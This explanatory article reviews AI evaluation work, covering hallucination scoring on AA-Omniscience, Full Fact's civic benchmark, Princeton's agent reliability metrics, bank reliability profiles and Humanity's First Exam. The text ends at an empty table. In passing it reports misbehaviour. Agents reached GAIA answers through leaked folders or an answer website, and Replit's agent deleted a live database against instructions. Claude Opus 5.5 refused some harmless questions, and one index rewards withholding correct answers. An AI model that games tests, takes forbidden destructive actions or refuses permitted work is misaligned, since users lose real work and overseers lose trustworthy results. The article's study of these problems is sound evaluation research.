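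No model led in every field. Claude 4.1 Opus was best in law, software engineering, and the humanities and social sciences. GPT-5.1 was best in business, and Grok 4 was best in health and in science, engineering and mathematics. The smaller Grok 4 Fast came sixteenth overall but seventh in science, engineering and mathematics. Larger models generally knew more facts but were not consistently better at abstaining.

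### The current table

Accuracy has risen quickly since then. The table shows the top-scoring model on the index at three dates, with the share of wrong answers calculated from the other two figures.

| Date | Version | Leader | Accuracy | Wrong answers | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 1 | Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 5 |
| August 2026 | 1 | Claude Fable 5 | 65% | 22% | 43 |
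| December 2026 | 1.1 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 67 |

Artificial Analysis published the August figures in an earlier edition of its leaderboard and the December figures in *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. The two versions' scores are not directly comparable, but the rise from 43 to 67 probably understates the improvement because most models scored lower on the new questions.

The leaders improved mainly by knowing more, not by abstaining more readily. Claude 4.1 Opus gave wrong answers to 48% of the questions it didn't get right, compared with about 63% for Claude Fable 5 and 57% for Claude Fable 5.2. The questions the newer models still don't get right are harder, so the higher rates don't show that these models are either better or worse at recognising what they don't know.

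GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy in April 2026, at 57%, according to Artificial Analysis. But *Bigger models are not the way* (arrowtsx.dev, 2026) gives GPT-5.5's hallucination rate in June as 86%, compared with 28% for GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model. In August, a model with only a billion parameters had the lowest rate, 1%. A model that small can answer few of the questions correctly, so it must have declined almost all of them.

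Google's unreleased Gemini 4 Carbon combines a low hallucination rate with substantial knowledge. Voss reports a rate of 4.2%, the lowest among models that answer at least 45% of the questions correctly. It therefore gives wrong answers to no more than about 2.3% of all questions (4.2% of the remaining 55%). When it gives a definite answer, it is right at least 95% of the time, compared with about 87% for Claude Fable 5.2.

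Claude Fable 5.2 leads overall but may not lead in every field. Artificial Analysis shows the current results by field as colours, from red for the lowest score in a field to green for the highest. The colours help a user choose a model for law, for example, but don't show whether that model knows more about law than about health. With about 500 questions per field on average, the 95% confidence interval for a model like Claude Fable 5.2 is about six points either way in each field, so a small lead could be due to chance.

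### How much the penalty decides

Claude Fable 5.2's lead over Gemini 4 Carbon depends on the penalty. With a penalty of 9, which suits a user who wants answers only at 90% confidence, Claude Fable 5.2 would score 79 − 9 × 12, or −29. Gemini 4 Carbon would score at least 45 − 9 × 2.3, or about 24. Claude Fable 5.2 might abstain more often if its instructions stated the higher penalty, which is a good reason to adopt Kalai and colleagues' proposal.

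Jackson and colleagues suggested that a later version might instead subtract only half a point for a wrong answer, partly because a program that always abstained had done so well. A model that answered every question and got half of them right would then score 25 instead of 0. Neither penalty is correct for everyone, so a single leaderboard could let readers choose their own and recalculate the score from the counts of right and wrong answers.

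The company's Intelligence Index, which combines nine benchmarks, includes accuracy and the hallucination rate as separate components, with weights of 10% and 5%. Unlike the Net Score, this combination can penalize a model for giving one more right answer. If a model with 79 right answers, 12 wrong ones and 9 abstentions replaces one abstention with a right answer, its accuracy rises by one point, which adds 0.1 to the Intelligence Index. But its hallucination rate also rises, from 12/21 (57%) to 12/20 (60%), which subtracts 0.14, so the model loses 0.04 points overall. A developer that tuned a model for this combined score would therefore have a slight reason to withhold correct answers.

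### Short facts and a private operator

A model that recalls facts well may still reason badly from them or misread a document. Most people use these models with web search, but AA-Omniscience tests them without it. Jackson and colleagues argue that built-in knowledge still matters because a model needs it to search well, for example to recognise what an abbreviation stands for. That is reasonable, but the score is still only indirect evidence about a chatbot with search. The questions are all in English, many of their sources are from the United States and Britain, and GPT-5 may have phrased them in ways that suit OpenAI's models.

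Artificial Analysis runs each model through the questions once. For a sample of models, the index had a standard deviation below 0.005 over ten runs. That figure is presumably on a scale from −1 to 1, which makes it less than half a point on a scale from −100 to 100. This supports using a single run for the total score. It doesn't show that a model answers each question the same way every time, because changes in individual answers largely cancel out over thousands of questions.

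Outsiders can't check the private answer key, so they have to trust the company to correct it. The company also works with some of the developers it ranks. It launched a separate benchmark with Google DeepMind in November 2026, the same month that an unreleased Google model had the lowest hallucination rate. Nothing suggests that the partnership affected the score. But the company's business depends on timely rankings, and only developers can give it early access to their models, so it has a reason to stay on good terms with them.

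Its commercial reach helps with the adoption problem that Kalai and colleagues identified. They cite a 2025 survey which found that hallucination benchmarks had trouble gaining adoption. AA-Omniscience is now part of a widely read index, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) includes it as a measure of factuality.

### Full Fact's public benchmark

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, is building a benchmark whose questions and results anyone can inspect. *A benchmark for AI to build trust* describes the charity's plan to ask leading models the same questions every day and assess the answers for factuality, transparency about sources and uncertainty, timeliness, consistency, and balance on civic questions. In an earlier trial, the charity found dozens of major errors in chatbots' assessments of false claims.

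The first report, Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, followed in October 2026 after ten weeks of daily questions. It covered five models, according to Disrupts' *AI chatbots fail civic fact tests, Full Fact benchmark finds*. Staff assessed by hand the answers to 22 questions, which ranged from simple facts to voter identification and support for asylum seekers. Full Fact published the questions and its own reference answers with the analysis.

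The models answered many questions reliably, and none repeated the main false claims behind some of the most sensitive ones. But they sometimes presented outdated rules as current, or gave a rule for one part of the UK as if it applied throughout the UK. These mistakes would be hard to find with AA-Omniscience because it excludes ambiguous questions, whereas someone asking about a benefit may not know that the answer depends on where they live. A good reply has to mention the missing condition, and a human fact-checker can judge whether it does.

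Repeating the questions daily also showed that some answers changed between days, which AA-Omniscience's single run cannot show. But 22 questions are far too few to rank five models, since each one is worth 4.5 percentage points, and assessing answers by hand is slow. Developers can also correct their models' answers to these questions without improving anything else. Full Fact could limit this by adding new questions as policies change, and it plans more reports over the next year.

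In August 2026, Full Fact argued that no independent body was systematically checking chatbots in the public interest. The Open Data Institute (ODI) has released a related open benchmark, CitizenQuery-UK, which contains questions about British public services. ODI's research director, Elena Simperl, described high levels of inconsistency in current systems. Critics can dispute specific reference answers in both the Full Fact and ODI projects, but in AA-Omniscience they can do so only for the public sample.

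## Princeton's agent reliability measurements

Full Fact's daily questions showed that a chatbot's answer can change from day to day. An agent has many more chances to vary, because it may take dozens of steps to finish a task and can go wrong at any of them. Researchers at Princeton University built a harness for running agents in large numbers, then used it to measure how reliably the agents work.

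### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

Kapoor and Stroebl (2025) introduced the harness, known as HAL, in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*. It spreads runs over hundreds of virtual machines, which cuts evaluation time from weeks to hours. They tested nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web navigation, science and customer service. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000, or less than $2 each. To their surprise, higher reasoning effort lowered accuracy in most runs. That may not hold for newer models, since GPT-6 Astra's score on the audit benchmark described earlier tripled between its lowest and highest effort.

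HAL compares scaffolds as well as models, and the choice of scaffold can greatly change a model's score. One of its benchmarks, CORE-Bench, tests whether agents can reproduce scientific results. Princeton University's *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)* page lists the model's scores on the hard version as 33% with HAL's general-purpose scaffold and 42% with one called CORE-Agent. Princeton University's *Claude Opus 4.5* page lists a score of 78% for the same model with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Claude Code was also the cheapest of the three, at $87 for the whole benchmark.

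Kapoor and Stroebl published all the agents' logs, which contain 2.5 billion tokens of model calls. The logs can show when an agent got a right answer without doing the task. In December 2025, the Princeton group removed one scaffold's results from an airline customer-service benchmark because the scaffold's worked examples included test items, according to Princeton University's *TAU-bench Airline* page.

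Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* describes three leaks that a later audit of HAL's general-purpose scaffold found on GAIA, a benchmark of research questions for AI assistants. Agents had access to a folder containing the answers, and the names of other folders revealed which benchmark they were taking. In many cases an agent went straight to a website that hosts the GAIA answers. The audit also found that a missing software component had made agents fail every task with an Excel file. The leaks could raise scores and the missing component lowered them, and nobody could have separated the two effects by looking at the leaderboard.

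By March 2026, the group had stopped adding new models to the main HAL leaderboard so it could focus on reliability. It still uses the harness for that work.

### Twelve metrics

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took their approach from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures can kill people. Engineers in those fields want to know whether a system behaves the same way each time, copes with disturbances, fails in foreseeable ways and keeps the damage small. Rabanser and colleagues turned these four concerns into twelve metrics for agents, each scored from 0 (worst) to 1 (best).

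| Dimension | Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs of a task all succeed or all fail |
| | Action types | Whether runs use the same mix of actions |
| | Action order | Whether runs take those actions in the same order |
| | Resources | How steady the cost, time and number of calls are |
| Robustness | Faults | Share of accuracy kept when tools fail |
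| | Environment | Share kept when data formats and tool names change |
| | Wording | Share kept when the request is phrased differently |
| Predictability | Calibration | How closely confidence matches the success rate |
| | Discrimination | Whether confidence is higher on successes than on failures |
| | Brier score | Both of these at once |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of runs that break no rule |
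| | Harm severity | How mild the violations are when they occur |

If p is the share of runs in which an agent solves a task, its outcome consistency on that task is

(2p − 1)²

and the benchmark score is the average over tasks. An agent that succeeds in four of five runs has p = 0.8 and scores 0.6², or 0.36. With three successes in five it scores only 0.04. It scores 1 for five successes and also for none.

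Counting constant failure as consistent keeps the metric separate from accuracy. Users can also plan around constant failures, as with the steady model described earlier. Under pass^k, by contrast, an agent scores zero on a task it always fails.

This formula corrects the one in the preprint. Rabanser and colleagues had used an estimate of variance that was slightly too large for pass-or-fail data, so every task with mixed outcomes scored zero. Four outside readers independently spotted the mistake. The corrected formula still scores erratic agents too high when there are few runs. An agent with a 50% chance of passing each attempt should score 0, but over five runs it averages 0.20 because its results sometimes agree by luck.

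The two action metrics compare the logs of each pair of runs. Suppose an agent searches, reads and calculates in one run, and reads, searches and calculates in another. The first metric compares the mix of actions, which is identical, so it is 1. The second compares their order. Turning one sequence into the other takes two edits, and each sequence has three actions, so the second metric is 1 − 2/3, or 0.33. Resource consistency is based on how much cost, time and number of calls vary. The standard deviation of each is divided by its mean, and v is the average of these ratios. Resource consistency is e^(−v), which is 0.74 when v is 0.3.

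The Princeton robustness score is an agent's accuracy under a disturbance divided by its ordinary accuracy, capped at 1. An agent whose accuracy falls from 60% to 45% when users rephrase their requests scores 0.75.

Predictability uses the Brier score, which in this version is

1 − average of (confidence − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 for success and 0 for failure. An agent that is 90% confident loses 0.01 when it succeeds and 0.81 when it fails. The three imaginary systems from the discussion of calibration would score 0.79 (A, the same confidence for everything), 0.76 (B, perfect discrimination but far too confident) and 0.88 (C, good at both).

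Overall reliability is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Safety has its own score:

1 − (share of runs with a violation × average severity of those violations)

Severity is 0.25, 0.5 or 1. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of the average because the worst failures are rare. An agent that behaves well 99% of the time and catastrophically the other 1% would get a high safety score, and averaging that score with its other scores would make the agent look even better. They recommend treating safety as a condition an agent must meet before the others count.

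### How they ran the tests

The study covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. Each model attempted the 165 GAIA questions and 26 tasks from τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark that introduced pass^k. In τ-bench, an agent talks to a simulated airline passenger, looks things up in a database and changes bookings. The agent passes if the database ends up in the right state.

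Rabanser and colleagues ran every task five times under identical conditions. Where they could, they set the temperature, which controls how random a model's choice of words is, to zero. The runs still differed, because small rounding differences in the hardware can change a word, which then affects everything after it. The researchers acknowledge that zero temperature may make agents look more consistent than they are in ordinary use.

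GPT-4o then rewrote each request in five ways, adding typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments like those real users write. To test how the agent handled changes in its environment, software renamed fields and changed formats, such as "14:00:00" to "2:00 PM". For the predictability measure, the agent reviewed its finished work and rated its confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-4o also checked the logs for violations, such as refunding too much, skipping an identity check or giving in to a passenger who demands an exception.

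The fault test exposes agents to few errors. It injects a fault, such as a timeout, into 20% of calls, but the published code then retries the call up to three times, with recovery chances of 30%, 50% and 70%. All three retries fail 10.5% of the time, so the agent has to deal with an error in only about 2% of calls. An agent that makes 30 calls has a roughly even chance of seeing no such errors. High scores on this metric are therefore weak evidence that an agent can handle a real outage.

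Rabanser and colleagues used one scaffold for each benchmark and concede that other scaffolds could give quite different results. Claude Opus 4.5's results on CORE-Bench suggest how large the difference could be, so a company that runs one of these models in Claude Code can't assume that the group's figures apply. They plan to test Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex next.

### Small overall gains

Accuracy rose steeply over the 24 months, but reliability rose much less. The table compares three models on the 26 τ-bench tasks, using data from Princeton University's *Claude 3 Haiku*, *GPT-5.2* and *GPT-5.5* pages.

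| | Claude 3 Haiku | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | March 2024 | December 2025 | April 2026 |
| Accuracy | 20.5% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Consistency | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Predictability | 0.38 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| Robustness | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Overall reliability | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Safety (separate) | 0.55 | 0.97 | 0.96 |

The trend is weaker on GAIA. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 are more accurate there than their predecessors but no more reliable. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench's fixed set of tools makes steady behaviour easier, while agents on GAIA work on the open web.

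Comparing the two slopes exaggerates how far reliability lags behind accuracy, because even a weak agent can score high on reliability. Averaged over both benchmarks, Claude 3 Haiku solved one task in six but scored 0.69 for reliability, largely because it failed consistently. The most reliable agent scored 0.87, with an accuracy of 74.6%. Its shortfall from perfect reliability was 58% smaller than Haiku's, and its failure rate was 70% smaller. Reliability therefore improved less than accuracy, but more than Rabanser and colleagues' phrase "small improvements" suggests.

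More than three-quarters of that rise came from predictability. Consistency rose from 0.72 to 0.82 and robustness from 0.92 to 0.94, and the case for a plateau is strongest for these two dimensions.

Two benchmarks are also a limited basis for a general claim, as Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge. With 26 tasks, the 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.5's accuracy on similar airline tasks extends about 14 points either way. That is precise enough to show that GPT-5.5 beats Claude 3 Haiku, but not whether it beats Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 82.1%. In AI as Normal Technology's *New Paper*, which announced the preprint, the group called the gains "modest" after testing 14 models.

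### Consistency

Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-5.5 differ more than is apparent from their aggregate scores. Their outcome consistency on τ-bench is 0.76 and 0.83, which looks like slow progress. The results behind these scores can be worked out from the number of runs per task. Rabanser and colleagues describe five runs, but the tracker's current τ-bench figures fit three. GPT-5.5's 79.5% is 62 successes in 78 attempts, at three per task, and no whole number of successes in 130 attempts, at five per task, gives that percentage. With three runs, a task scores 1 if they all agree and 1/9 if they don't.

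GPT-5.5's score then means that 21 tasks had the same result in every run and five had mixed results. To reach 62 successes, it must have solved 18 or 19 tasks in every run and failed two or three in every run. Claude 3 Haiku had 19 unanimous tasks, but it failed at least 16 of them every time. An airline would call GPT-5.5 far more reliable, but outcome consistency doesn't capture that difference because it ignores accuracy by design. The metric is therefore most useful for comparing agents of similar accuracy.

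It also answers the objection that agents will become reliable as they become more capable. Rabanser and colleagues accept that an agent with 100% accuracy is also perfectly consistent. Below that level, a more accurate agent can be less consistent. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 solves 62.8% of tasks and has an outcome consistency of 0.60, according to Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for GAIA. The older Gemini 2.5 Pro solves 52.5% but scores 0.73 for consistency, so a user could learn its limits more quickly.

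Agents also tend to choose the same kinds of action each time but take them in a different order. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 scores 0.71 for consistency in action types and 0.53 for consistency in order. Varying order is a nuisance for a company that has to audit an agent's work, even when the result is right. It may not matter to other users, and an agent that can find several routes to an answer may cope better when one is blocked. Rabanser and colleagues let users omit this metric, and make a similar allowance for brainstorming tools, which should not produce the same ideas every time.

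Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues think larger models vary more between runs because they have more ways to approach a task. Reasoning models were generally more reliable than others, though on τ-bench they were not much more consistent.

### Confidence

Rabanser and colleagues report that calibration has improved noticeably while discrimination has not kept up. Princeton's *Provider* page for Google has a clear example from the GAIA benchmark.

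| | Accuracy | Calibration | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.7% | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 79.2% | 0.79 | 0.57 |

The newer model's calibration is better, but its confidence is hardly any use for telling which answers are wrong (0.5 is chance).

The gain in calibration may not reflect better self-knowledge either. An agent that reports 100% confidence on every task has calibration and Brier scores equal to its accuracy. Gemini 3.5 Flash's calibration of 0.79 and accuracy of 79.2% fit this pattern almost exactly, and so do the two Gemini Flash models' results on τ-bench. For these models, better calibration seems to come mostly from solving more tasks at the same high confidence. Predictability, which accounts for most of the rise in the overall score, is thus less independent of capability than Rabanser and colleagues intended.

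GPT-5.5's improvement is more convincing. On τ-bench, its calibration was 0.89, well above its accuracy, and its discrimination was 0.72, up from 0.57 for GPT-5.2. Claude models had the best calibration overall. On GAIA, Claude Opus 4.7 was the only model whose confidence was consistently lower than its accuracy.

Rabanser and colleagues asked agents to rate their own confidence because most companies that use commercial models have no access to the models' internals. The results therefore show what those companies can expect in practice. Self-assessment may not be the best method, since researchers can get better estimates from a model's internal probabilities or from a second model trained to predict failure.

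### Rewording and faults

Most agents kept nearly all their accuracy when tools failed or formats changed. Rewording the request lowered accuracy more, especially on GAIA, where Gemini 2.5 Flash kept 69% of its accuracy, falling from 46.7% to about 32%. Gemini 3.5 Flash kept 88% and GPT-5.5 kept 91%.

Rabanser and colleagues find it counterintuitive that agents cope with technical failures but are sensitive to changes in phrasing. This is partly because the fault test is mild. Another likely cause, which they suggest, is that reading a GAIA question slightly differently can lead an agent to run a different web search, and the error then grows with each step. On τ-bench, the small set of tools limits the effect of a misreading.

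However, the rewordings are not always equivalent to the original. One sample request asks for the population of the capital of the country with the Eiffel Tower, and one of GPT-4o's versions names Paris, which removes a step. A reader commenting on AI as Normal Technology noticed that another version turned three checked bags into three bags in total, which could change what the agent should book. That example came from a different set of rewordings than the main results use, but it shows how easily a paraphrase can alter a task. Some of the accuracy that agents lost may be due to GPT-4o changing the tasks, and human checks of the rewritten requests would show how much.

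### Fewer violations

Safety improved most clearly. Claude 3 Haiku broke at least one rule in 64% of its τ-bench runs, compared with 6% for GPT-5.5. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations across all models.

The remaining violations are only slightly milder, with an average severity of 0.70 for Claude 3 Haiku and 0.60 for GPT-5.5, where 0.5 is medium and 1 is high. GPT-5.5's average comes from about five runs, too few to tell whether severity has changed. GPT-4o, which judged the logs, is older and weaker than most of the recent agents, so it may miss subtle violations. Rabanser and colleagues list the AI judge as a limitation and want to check its judgments against people's.

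The Princeton researchers argue that these metrics could have given advance warning of several real failures, including when Replit's AI coding assistant deleted a live database against instructions. They did not run the metrics on Replit's system, so this is a reasonable guess made in hindsight. Showing that the scores predict such accidents would require testing an agent before its release and then recording what went wrong afterwards.

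### What faulty answer keys did to the results

The study uses only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the remaining 24. Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for the checked tasks lists the errors. Some answer keys contained the wrong passenger details. Others required the agent to break the airline's policy, for example by cancelling a flight that wasn't eligible for cancellation. Some tasks were ambiguous, and some asked for bookings on dates in the past.

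An agent that correctly refuses a forbidden cancellation fails such a task, and it also looks overconfident if it was confident in refusing. The group published results for both versions. The figures below come from Princeton University's *GPT-5.2 (xhigh)* page for all 50 tasks, its counterpart for the 26 checked ones, and the university's *Agent* page for o1, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024.

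| | All 50 tasks | 26 checked tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 at its highest effort: accuracy | 51.6% | 67.7% |
| GPT-5.2 at its highest effort: calibration | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| o1: accuracy | 49.6% | 72.3% |
| o1: predictability | 0.64 | 0.75 |

If both columns come from the same runs, GPT-5.2 passed only about a third of the faulty tasks. Predictability and safety improved for almost every agent on the checked tasks, while consistency and robustness showed no regular change.

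Besides lowering every agent's score, the errors in the answer key made agents appear worse at judging their own work than they were. A developer who trained an agent on the faulty tasks would also have taught it to break policy. The correction changed which model came out ahead, because o1 gained 23 points and GPT-5.2 gained 16. GPT-5.2 had been slightly ahead on the full set, but o1 led on the checked tasks.

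### From a score to a claim about one agent

Rabanser and colleagues want organisations to set minimum scores for consistency and safety before deploying an agent, based on how much the agent does alone. An agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks can still be a good assistant to someone who checks its output, but that failure rate could be unacceptable if nobody does. The group also used the preprint to advise policymakers. Princeton University's *RFC AI Agent Security*, a response to a request for information, cites more than 500 benchmark runs as evidence that agents fail even when nobody attacks them.

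The scores can't yet support a guarantee like the one engineers give for a braking system. Such a guarantee requires a clear definition of failure, a known mix of tasks and stated operating conditions. Rabanser and colleagues accept that AI agents have none of these in general, since an agent may encounter any web page, tool or request. They describe their metrics as a working measure until the field has something more formal.

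Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) try to supply the missing conditions one agent at a time in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a proposal for banks. They circulated a working draft for comment in September 2026. Mike Hsu is a former acting head of the US agency that supervises national banks, and several of the other contributors work at MLCommons, which develops AI benchmarks. The draft defines reliability as assurance that an agent stays within intended limits, which is closer to Princeton's safety dimension than to its overall score.

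Each profile is a claim about one agent as a bank has set it up, including its model version, tools and access rights. It covers how independently the agent works, where it may operate, which actions it may take and what controls contain it. For instance, the claim might be that a trading-surveillance agent closes low-risk alerts by itself but passes on any that involve a restricted security. That claim is false if the agent handles one of those restricted-security alerts alone. A claim that a person approves every important step also fails if the logs show that people approve without looking.

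As in Princeton's scheme, good average performance can't make up for a safety failure, so an agent that misses a required safety minimum gets no profile. The evidence comes in three grades: the bank's own assertion, tests the bank runs on the agent in its real environment, and the same tests run by a qualified outsider. A separate type of profile would report results under shared conditions so that banks can compare agents. Princeton's scores could help a bank choose which model to try, but they could not replace tests of the finished system.

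Keeping the profiles current will be a lot of work, because a new model version, an added tool or wider access can void a profile or force the bank to repeat some of the tests. The bank BNY reports that 20,000 of its employees are building agents on one internal platform. In response, Hsu and colleagues propose a profile for the platform itself, which sets limits that the software enforces on every agent built there. Each agent's profile relies on those limits, so if one agent gets past them, all the other agents' profiles also become void.

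## Humanity's First Exam: repeated runs of easy questions

An agent may fail a long task because it misread the request, a tool broke or it made a mistake at the tenth step. Humanity's First Exam rules out most of these causes by asking models short, easy questions, six times each, without tools. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, released it on 24 November 2026 on Kaggle, Google's website for machine-learning competitions. Faisal (2026) points out in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that the name contrasts with Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions that require expert knowledge.

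The exam has 544 prompts covering 20 skills, and 316 of them include an image. Google DeepMind published 112 prompts, about 20%, and keeps the rest private. One public prompt shows a group of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam. The answer is four. Another shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word. The answer is green, yellow, white, blue and blue.

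The prompts form 136 families of four, each with one seed prompt and three variants that test the same skill. Variants can differ from the seed in more than wording. For example, the four prompts in the neon sign's family each use a different picture. Of the other three prompts, one asks for the colour of the second letter in each word, one for the colour of every vowel, and one for the colour of the second consonant in each word.

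### Choosing questions that models fail

Kelly and colleagues first collected widely shared social media posts about elementary mistakes by new models. They used these to list skills, then wrote new seed prompts for each skill. A seed had to be solvable with common sense, and a failure by a leading model had to be easy to explain and look absurd. At least one of five models also had to fail the seed at least once in four attempts. Every variant had to pass a similar test with seven models.

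Four people then attempted each of 315 seeds, and the researchers kept the 251 families whose seed at least three of the four had solved. An audit removed 115 of these families (46%) for faults such as ambiguous pictures, wrong reference answers or variants that changed the task. A high share is unsurprising, because a correct answer counts as a failure when the reference answer is wrong, so collecting failures also collects faulty prompts. A few faulty prompts may have survived the audit.

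Because of this selection, the scores also can't be read as everyday error rates. Suppose that out of 1,000 easy questions, models get 900 wrong 0.1% of the time and 100 wrong 10% of the time, for an overall error rate of about 1.1%. If a question enters the exam only after at least one failure in 20 attempts (five models with four attempts each), about 18 of the 900 and 88 of the 100 get in. The error rate on the selected questions is about 8%, more than seven times the overall rate.

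Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that they did not sample everyday questions uniformly. They point out that 16 of the 18 models in their main comparison came out after they had finished collecting prompts, so those models' failures played no part in the first tests of seeds and variants. This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because new models often share their predecessors' weaknesses. Answers from models in the comparison also influenced the later audit and the choice of which variant to drop from each original family of five prompts.

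### Sixteen right answers

Humanity's First Exam estimates each prompt's pass@4 (the chance that at least one of four answers is right) and pass^4 (the chance that all four are right) from a model's six answers, using the counting method described earlier.

| Right answers out of six | pass@4 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 67% | 0% |
| 2 | 93% | 0% |
| 3 | 100% | 0% |
| 4 | 100% | 7% |
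| 5 | 100% | 33% |
| 6 | 100% | 100% |

They then combine the four prompts in a family. If a₁ to a₄ are the prompts' pass@4 scores and b₁ to b₄ are their pass^4 scores,

family pass@4 = 1 − (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)(1 − a₃)(1 − a₄)

family pass^4 = b₁ × b₂ × b₃ × b₄

Each family has four prompts, and the model answers each prompt four times. Family pass@4 is the chance that at least one of the 16 answers is right, and family pass^4 is the chance that all 16 are right. The published scores are averages over the 136 families, and Kelly and colleagues call the difference between the two the Family Reliability Gap.

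Family pass^4 is very strict. A model that answers 23 out of 24 correctly in a family has 96% accuracy but a family pass^4 of only 33%. Family pass@4 is extremely lenient, since a model that always solves one prompt and never solves the other three still scores 100%. Nearly every model therefore scores close to 100% on it, and the gap between the two scores adds little to what family pass^4 already shows.

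### The leader's repeatable mistakes

Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The top five got 96% to 98% of single attempts right and all had a family pass@4 of 100%, but their family pass^4 averaged 85.8%. Across all 18 models, the gap between family pass@4 and family pass^4 ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points. The table shows nine of the models at the highest reasoning effort tested.

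| Model | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass^4 | Family pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 98.4% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 97.9% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 98.0% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
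| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 85.4% | 60.9% | 25.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

GPT-6.2 Astra's first three scores are almost identical, so its results hardly changed between runs. Only one pattern fits its published percentages: it failed eleven prompts all six times, solved another only once in six attempts, missed two others once each, and answered the remaining 530 correctly every time. On this exam it is very close to the imaginary steady model described earlier, which always fails the same items.

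GPT-6.2 Astra made a mistake on 14 of the exam's 544 prompts, or about one in 39. Some press coverage gives a different impression. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reports that about one in thirteen easy questions trips up the best model, but that figure refers to families of four prompts. The article also opens with a question that someone asks a hundred times and a chatbot occasionally gets wrong, whereas the exam asks each question six times.

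Smaller models are more erratic. GPT-6 Luna's pass@4 is 24 points above its pass^4, so it solves many prompts on some runs but not on others. On average across the 18 models, roughly half the shortfall in family pass^4 came from prompts that a model never solved and half from prompts that it solved on only some runs.

Kelly and colleagues conclude that when leading models fail these tasks, the cause is rarely a lack of capability, since they solve at least one prompt in nearly every family. GPT-6.2 Astra's results are hard to reconcile with this conclusion. The model can generally read colours and count objects, but it failed eleven specific questions on all six attempts, and there is little reason to think a seventh attempt would have gone better.

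Anthropic's safety systems blocked 1.6% of Claude Opus 5.5's answers to these harmless questions. Kelly and colleagues count refusals as failures, which makes sense for a user who needs an answer. The refusals lowered the model's family pass^4 from 67.4% to 63.0%. No OpenAI or Google model had any refusals.

The table is less useful for measuring progress between model generations. GPT-5.5 has a family pass^4 of 51.7%, compared with 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra, but part of that gap exists because Humanity's First Exam selected prompts that GPT-5.5 and other models of its time answered incorrectly.

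### Comparison with independent errors

If a model's failures on the four prompts in a family were independent, its family pass^4 would be about the fourth power of its pass^4. For Gemini 4 Carbon, that would be 0.938⁴, or 77.4%, and its actual family pass^4 is 80.5%. If its failures came from a few missing skills, they would cluster in the same families, and its family pass^4 could be as high as about 94%. The twelve best models score only 1.9 to 7.8 points higher than they would if their failures were independent, so a model that fails one prompt is only slightly more likely to fail the others in the family.

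Repeated attempts at the same prompt are far from independent. If GPT-6.2 Astra had an independent 97.8% chance of being right on every attempt, it would get all 16 answers right in 70% of families, but it actually did so in 92.4%. Its mistakes recur on the same question but seldom occur on similar ones. A company could find out that the model misreads a particular diagram by testing it once or twice. Success on that diagram would be weaker evidence that the model can read another one, even if the two look much alike to a person.

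Different models also tend to fail the same prompt in a family. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, with 78 wrong answers in 108 attempts. The other three prompts together had 11 failed attempts. Kelly and colleagues had checked that family by hand and found the task consistent and the answer clear. The variant may still be harder in a way that people don't notice, for instance because one object partly hides another. Such families make it hard to tell how much of a low score comes from sensitivity to trivial changes, since some changes may not be trivial for a model.

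### Visual mistakes and extra reasoning

About 73% of wrong answers came from errors in visual perception. The most common were misjudging a position, direction or path in an image (31% of all wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%). In 40% of the cases where a model failed a prompt, its answer was nearly right, either off by one or with a single wrong element. In 8% of wrong answers, the model answered a more familiar question than the one asked, for example by giving the usual answer to a well-known riddle when a crucial detail had been changed.

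Claude Fable 5.2, one of the models under test, assigned these causes after reading one failed answer for each model and prompt. No human systematically checked its labels. When Gemini 4 Carbon repeated the labelling, it chose the same cause in 84% of cases and put the share of visual errors at 72%, so the main finding probably doesn't depend on which model assigned the causes.

Extra reasoning helped much more with text and symbols than with images. The table compares family pass^4 at low effort and at the highest effort tested.

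| Type of task | Gemini 4 Carbon, low | Gemini 4 Carbon, high | GPT-6.2 Astra, low | GPT-6.2 Astra, highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
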